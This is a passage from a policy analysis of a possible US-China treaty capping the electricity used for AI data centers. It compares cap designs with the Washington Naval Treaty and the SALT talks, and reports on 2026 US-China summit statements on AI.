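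The history supports only part of this argument. The treaty left the United States with old battleships, but it also stopped Japan from building new ones. America's shortage of carriers and cruisers came mainly from Congress. The forum post estimates that Japan's navy was about 80 percent as large as America's in December 1941, rather than the 60 percent set by the treaty. If that is right, the United States would have been in a stronger position if it had built up to its treaty limits.

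The R Street Institute also blames the difficulty of verification, but that hardly fits the naval case, because battleships are easy to count and Japan announced its departure in advance. Japan hid the guns and armor of its Yamato-class battleships, but it started building them after the limits had lapsed. The institute's second example, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program after the 1972 ban, is a much better example of hidden violations. That example is relevant to small AI sites, but a gigawatt data center is far harder to hide than a laboratory.

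Megawatts are a fairly close equivalent of naval tonnage for AI, though R Street says AI has none. Inspectors can measure megawatts, which, like tons, indicate the size of a force better than its strength.

An abrupt end to a power cap would be more dangerous than R Street's naval example suggests. The United States could still outbuild Japan after 1936 once Congress paid for the ships, whereas American companies would have the money when a power cap ended but might wait five years or more for electricity.

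### Equal launchers, unequal missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a different mismatch in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, the Interim Agreement of May 1972, froze missile launchers at roughly existing levels. It counted launchers "operational or under construction" (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), so each side again got credit for unfinished weapons. The agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The figures in the table come from *SALT II*, a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office.

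| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles, 1972 limit | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile submarines, 1972 limit | 44 | 62 |
| Missiles and heavy bombers, Soviet offer of October 1974 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Missiles and heavy bombers, Vladivostok accord of November 1974 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

American officials accepted the lower numbers in 1972 because the United States had better technology. Its missiles were more accurate, and many carried MIRVs, separate warheads that one missile can send to different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which defended the agreement, also argued that Soviet programs would have continued without it, while the agreement did not affect American programs.

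A document published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) criticizes that comparison for ignoring the forces each side had when the talks began. Estimates of uncapped AI power are open to a similar criticism because they depend on forecasts of what each country would build, and either government could choose the forecast that suited its case.

Congress objected to the unequal numbers and, in an amendment sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, asked that any future treaty not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The administration backed the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*. The president could not easily ignore the request, since a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

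The United States then bargained for launchers it had no plans to build. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered limits of 2,200 American launchers and 2,400 Soviet ones, the American program called for only 1,976. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told President Gerald Ford that building up to 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary, and that 200 extra Soviet launchers would bring no meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equality because of the political reaction at home. At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 each, 424 more than the American program called for.

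China would be in a similar position under an equal cap of 20 gigawatts in 2027, when it could probably run only 12. The 1974 talks suggest that a government may value the right to an equal limit even if it cannot reach that limit soon. Its rival may also take that right seriously, since Brezhnev at first wanted the United States to promise not to use its full allowance.

Like an equal power cap, the Vladivostok deal would have required cuts only from the side with more. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and would have had to give up roughly 100. Ford argued that the real effect was larger because American intelligence expected the Soviet force to grow. *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* judged that the deal placed no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons. At least for the United States, this was clearly true of the limit on total launchers.

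American officials disagreed about how much leverage unbuilt weapons gave them in a negotiation. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger thought American leverage came from the country's capacity for a major buildup. Two of Kissinger's advisers, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, thought it came from programs already under way, such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The naval conference supports the advisers' view, since Britain and Japan were bargaining over ships already in the yards. By that standard, China's spare electricity would give it little leverage until it had chips to use it. American data centers under construction would count for more than a forecast of 80 gigawatts in 2030.

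Equal launcher numbers also left a dispute over throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. Soviet missiles had up to 120 percent more throw-weight, while American missiles carried almost twice as many warheads, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, so each political camp could cite the measure that favored its case. Schlesinger feared that large, accurate Soviet missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads could destroy 90 percent of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. Kissinger replied that submarines and bombers would survive to retaliate. The Vladivostok accord did not limit throw-weight, but Schlesinger accepted it because the United States remained free to build larger missiles.

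Under an equal cap in megawatts, the US would have more computing power than China because its chips are more efficient, but it could lose that lead. The Soviet Union first successfully tested a missile with multiple independently targeted warheads (a MIRV) in August 1973, 15 months after SALT I, which had relied on America's lead in that technology. Likewise, if Chinese chips became as efficient as American ones, the fivefold US lead under a tight cap in 2030 would disappear without either country breaking the treaty.

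### Where the comparison breaks down

The naval treaty saved governments money when voters wanted lower spending. A power cap would mostly restrict private companies that expect to profit from their data centers, so governments would save little and could lose tax revenue. Leaders would need another reason to accept a cap, such as fear of what AI might do.

In 1921, the United States had both the money and the shipyards to outbuild its rivals. In AI, neither the United States nor China can threaten to outbuild the other as convincingly, because the United States is short of electricity and China is short of chips.

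AI hardware changes much faster than battleships did. Hughes wanted navies to wait until a capital ship was 17 years old before starting work on its replacement, so the balance fixed in 1922 would shift slowly. If chips keep improving at their recent pace, the computing possible under a fixed power cap would grow almost 18-fold in ten years.

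## What each government would want from a power cap

Neither government has said whether it would want a power cap or what it would want from one. Their public statements on AI give some idea of their priorities. The rest is inferred from estimates of each country's chips and electricity.

### What the two governments have said

Around the start of September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for talks on AI. The two countries would have to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would first have to show that any rules worked equally well on its own companies. Both conditions appear in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

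On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, dismissed a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that a Chinese offer to slow down might or might not change his mind.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. On September 24 Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day.

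After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House published its version in a fact sheet, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry included its version in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

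Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

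None of the reported terms from either summit limits electricity, data centers or computing. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unfinished business there is tariff cuts and the trade truce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A power cap would fit badly with Beijing's demand to separate security from competition, because it would restrict harmless AI as much as dangerous AI. An equal cap would easily meet Beijing's demand that rules apply to American companies, since at first it would probably restrict only them. Washington seems to want the opposite. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly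 of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support Cui's view, since he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

### How each side would rank the designs

Besides the equal cap, the freeze and the additions cap, negotiators could choose an equal limit on computing, measured in H100-equivalents, or set different megawatt limits for the two countries. The next table compares all five, using a two-to-one ratio in America's favor as an example of different limits.

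The columns for scarce Chinese chips use the central estimates, with the treaty starting at the end of 2027 and results given for 2030. Every design leaves the United States with about half the AI power it would otherwise run, so the designs differ in how much China keeps. The columns for plentiful Chinese chips use invented numbers, in which both countries run 80 gigawatts when the treaty starts and would run 100 and 150 three years later without it. American chips do five times as much computing per megawatt throughout.

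| Design | Scarce chips: US and China | US lead in computing | Plentiful chips: US and China | US lead in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 80 and 35 GW | 11.4 times | 100 and 150 GW | 3.3 times |
| Equal cap of 40 GW, or 80 GW if chips are plentiful | 40 and 35 GW | 5.7 times | 80 and 80 GW | 5 times |
| Freeze | 35 and 12 GW | 14.6 times | 80 and 80 GW | 5 times |
| Additions cap, 2 GW a year | 41 and 18 GW | 11.4 times | 86 and 86 GW | 5 times |
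| Equal limit on computing | 40 and 35 GW | 5.7 times | 80 and 150 GW | 2.7 times |
| Two-to-one ratio | 40 and 20 GW | 10 times | 80 and 40 GW | 10 times |

While China is short of chips, Washington would probably rank the freeze first, followed by the additions cap, the two-to-one ratio, the equal cap and the equal limit on computing. Beijing would rank them in reverse. The equal cap and the computing limit give the same result in 2030 because neither restricts China by then. Later, the equal cap would stop China at 40 gigawatts, while the computing limit would let it keep adding weak chips until it ran 200 gigawatts and matched US computing.

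If China had plenty of chips, the equal cap, the freeze and the additions cap would be almost the same treaty, because both countries would start from 80 gigawatts. All three would increase the American lead. Washington would rank them below the two-to-one ratio and above the computing limit, and Beijing would again rank the designs in the reverse order. The computing limit is the only design in those columns that Beijing would prefer to no treaty.

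Any change in the US lead over China in AI helps one government and hurts the other, so they could agree on a power cap only if both also wanted AI to develop more slowly. Washington would then have to accept a smaller lead, or Beijing a larger gap, in exchange for slower development.

### Quantity against efficiency

An equal cap that binds both countries would remove the American advantage in megawatts but preserve the American advantage in efficiency. This would eliminate more than half of the projected US lead in 2030. In return, the United States would gain some protection in case China has plenty of chips, because China could no longer make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

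Beijing faces the opposite trade-off. An equal cap would remove its current disadvantage in megawatts, but China could not use its surplus electricity for AI beyond the cap. That would rule out its most practical way of catching up while its chips are less efficient.

The two governments would therefore disagree about when a cap should apply as well as how many megawatts it should allow. China's AI power could pass America's around 2033 if the trends for 2030 continue. Beijing should want an equal cap that starts soon and ends before then, while Washington should want one that starts at about that time.

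### The commitment problem

A treaty that suits both governments today could still fail because one of them expects to be stronger later. In a 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war, the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight even though both would be better off with a settlement. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this happens when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, because the rising state can't concede enough today to make up for what its rival will lose.

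The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI is worth 100 points to the two countries together in each of two periods, and that racing wastes 10 of those points each period. If the United States races now, it gets 70 points in the first period and, because its early lead lasts, another 70 in the second, for a total of 140.

Suppose the United States signs a treaty instead. By the second period China has plenty of chips and could get 65 points by quitting the treaty, so it will insist on at least 65 to stay. That leaves the United States with 35 at most. Even if China gave up all 100 points in the first period, the American total would be 135. Washington would refuse, and the two countries would waste 20 points on a race.

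A deal would be possible if the shift were smaller. If China could get only 50 points by quitting, the United States could receive up to 150 under the treaty. In this example, the treaty can work as long as quitting is worth 60 points or less to China.

The US case for a treaty depends largely on whether an early lead in AI lasts. If it doesn't, racing would bring the United States 70 points in the first period and only 25 in the second, and a treaty would be easy to justify. Trump evidently thinks a lead does last, since he told reporters on November 20 that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI). Researchers who expect AI systems to build their own successors have a more specific reason to think a lead would last.

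Each country can expect to grow stronger in its own way. China's memory makers might expand quickly, and the United States might get more turbines and faster grid connections after 2028. Chinese officials who expect that expansion would not want a freeze at 12 gigawatts, and American officials who expect the grid to improve would not want one at 35 gigawatts.

On the central estimates, the American lead in computing grows from 8.8 times at the end of 2027 to 11.4 times at the end of 2030. If China then caught up in megawatts in 2033 and the efficiency gap stayed the same, the lead would fall to 5 times. So Washington has some reason to wait until about 2030 and then sign a cap, while Beijing has a reason to wait longer. But for an American president, waiting would mean asking China to commit just as its chip supply began to grow quickly.

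Slow American construction makes the problem worse. If China had stored chips, it would recover years sooner than the United States after a treaty ended. Beijing's threat to quit would therefore be more believable than Washington's, and its promise not to renegotiate would be less believable.

### Possible trades

Chip sales are the most obvious thing the United States could offer. The H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under license, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it wants to build its own chip industry. Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

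A strict cap would make Nvidia's chips more attractive to Beijing, because efficiency matters more when power is limited. If China filled a 10-gigawatt limit with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, it would have about 4 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H200s would give it 5.7 million, and its GB200 systems 10 million.

Such a trade would give China computing, Nvidia sales, and Washington a limit on how far China could expand. But China could keep the chips if it later abandoned the cap. The United States could reduce that risk by licensing a year's supply at a time, and only after inspections. The politics may be harder, because Democrats are signaling that they will push for strict export controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

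Beijing could include critical minerals in its offer. China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. A longer guarantee would help American manufacturers, but Beijing could easily withdraw it in the next dispute over chips. It has already threatened countermeasures against the November rule on rented computing.

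China could also sell transformers and other grid equipment to the United States, where buyers of large transformers wait more than two years on average. The sales would help American utilities connect customers sooner and bring orders to Chinese manufacturers. They would need their own agreement, since the tariff cuts under discussion cover only non-strategic goods, about $30 billion in each direction. American officials would probably object on security grounds to using Chinese equipment in the grid.

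Under an equal cap, extra transformers would not let American companies run more AI. They would mainly help the United States expand faster if the treaty collapsed, which would weaken a Chinese threat to quit. Beijing might refuse to sell them for that reason. The transformers would also not ease the shortage of gas turbines.

A staged cap deals with the commitment problem more directly by raising China's limit as its chip supply grows. In the next example, the American limit stays at 40 gigawatts, while China's starts at 15 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and rises by 5 a year until the two are equal.

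| End of year | US limit | China's limit | US gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40 GW | 15 GW | 10 GW | Nothing |
| 2029 | 40 GW | 20 GW | 25 GW | 2 GW |
| 2030 | 40 GW | 25 GW | 40 GW | 10 GW |
| 2033 | 40 GW | 40 GW | 85 GW | 85 GW |

The figures for 2033 extend the 2030 trends by three years and are very uncertain. They assume that each country would otherwise run 125 gigawatts.

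The United States would keep a lead of about 8 times in 2030, compared with 5.7 times if both countries were capped at 40 gigawatts from the start. China would get a written promise of equality, which has symbolic value, as the United States showed in 1974 when it insisted on equal numbers of missile launchers. But a later American president might refuse to allow the promised increases. If China's chip supply grew much faster than expected, Beijing would find increases of 5 gigawatts a year too slow and might quit.

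Review dates would let the two governments correct a bad forecast. A review in 2030, for example, could replace today's uncertain estimates with measured Chinese memory output and American grid connections. A country that had grown faster than expected could then ask for better terms.

But each country would have an incentive to build up as much capacity as it could before the review, especially capacity the cap did not count, such as stored chips and unused grid connections. Both would know that the treaty might end at that point. A safer rule would keep the limits in force unless both governments agreed to change them. That would protect the weaker side on paper, although neither government could force the other to stay in the treaty.

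### Whether to bargain at all

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will make American companies comply, and because it is behind and gains if others slow down while it speeds up. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

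The point about China being behind is partly right, but it does not apply to every cap design. An equal cap today would slow the United States and might leave China untouched, even if China never cheated. A freeze, however, would take away a larger share of China's future computing than of the United States'. Cheating is a serious risk at sites of around 100 megawatts or less, but a much smaller risk at gigawatt sites.

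Albert Wenger replies on Continuations that Washington and Moscow did not trust each other either, but agreed to the nuclear inspections he takes as his model. He thinks large data centers are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that talks require self-interest but not trust. It thinks Chinese leaders probably worry more about an American company rushing out a model nobody can control than about their own AI companies. If so, Beijing would have reason to want American developers slowed, even if that hurt its own somewhat. It could still cheat, but it would lose the limits on American developers if the treaty collapsed.

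Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI too general to control like a weapon. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing attack at noon, and inspectors would see no difference. They list the things that countries compete over, including computing time, engineers and electricity generation, and claim that none of them can be inspected or capped. (The authors acknowledge that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.)

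The claim is wrong for electricity, because a meter reading doesn't depend on what the models are doing. But because AI is general-purpose, a cap would hold back hospitals, software companies and other ordinary users along with the developers of dangerous models. Governments could exempt some of these uses, but inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and a power cap would lose much of its simplicity.

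Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools and rented computing, rather than negotiate a treaty. They cite estimates that American and allied control over these inputs will last five to ten years. Those estimates support bargaining now as much as they support refusing to, because if the advantage is temporary, the United States can get better treaty terms while it still has chips to offer or withhold. The argument for denial is stronger if an early lead in AI turns out to be permanent.

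Wenger thinks companies would gain from a slowdown too. He argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI developers are spending more and more for shrinking returns, but none can stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees, that urges the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. Their support makes his argument more plausible for AI developers, but the argument would not hold for chipmakers or data center builders, whose sales depend on expansion. Wenger accepts that a slowdown would probably cause a stock market correction but thinks a later correction would be worse.

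### Opposition to data centers in the United States

Local resistance could reduce how much Washington would give up under a cap. In the midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited data center growth, KJZZ reports. If that resistance and slow grid connections held American AI power to 45 gigawatts in 2030, the United States would give up only 5 gigawatts under an equal cap of 40, compared with the 40 it would give up on the central estimate. Beijing would then have less reason to offer anything in return, because it could expect American AI to slow without a treaty.

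Wenger expects a slowdown to be popular because opposition to data centers is one of the few things left and right agree on. But people who object to noise, pollution or higher bills don't necessarily want a treaty with China. Higher payments to their town might satisfy some of them, and Trump has urged communities to ask for payment: "Make them pay your community, but take advantage. Don't shut them off."

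Trump also said on November 20 that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he carried this out, a cap that counted only data centers on each country's own territory would become less attractive to Washington, because American companies could no longer expand overseas. The ban and local resistance at home would leave those companies with fewer places to build, with or without a treaty.
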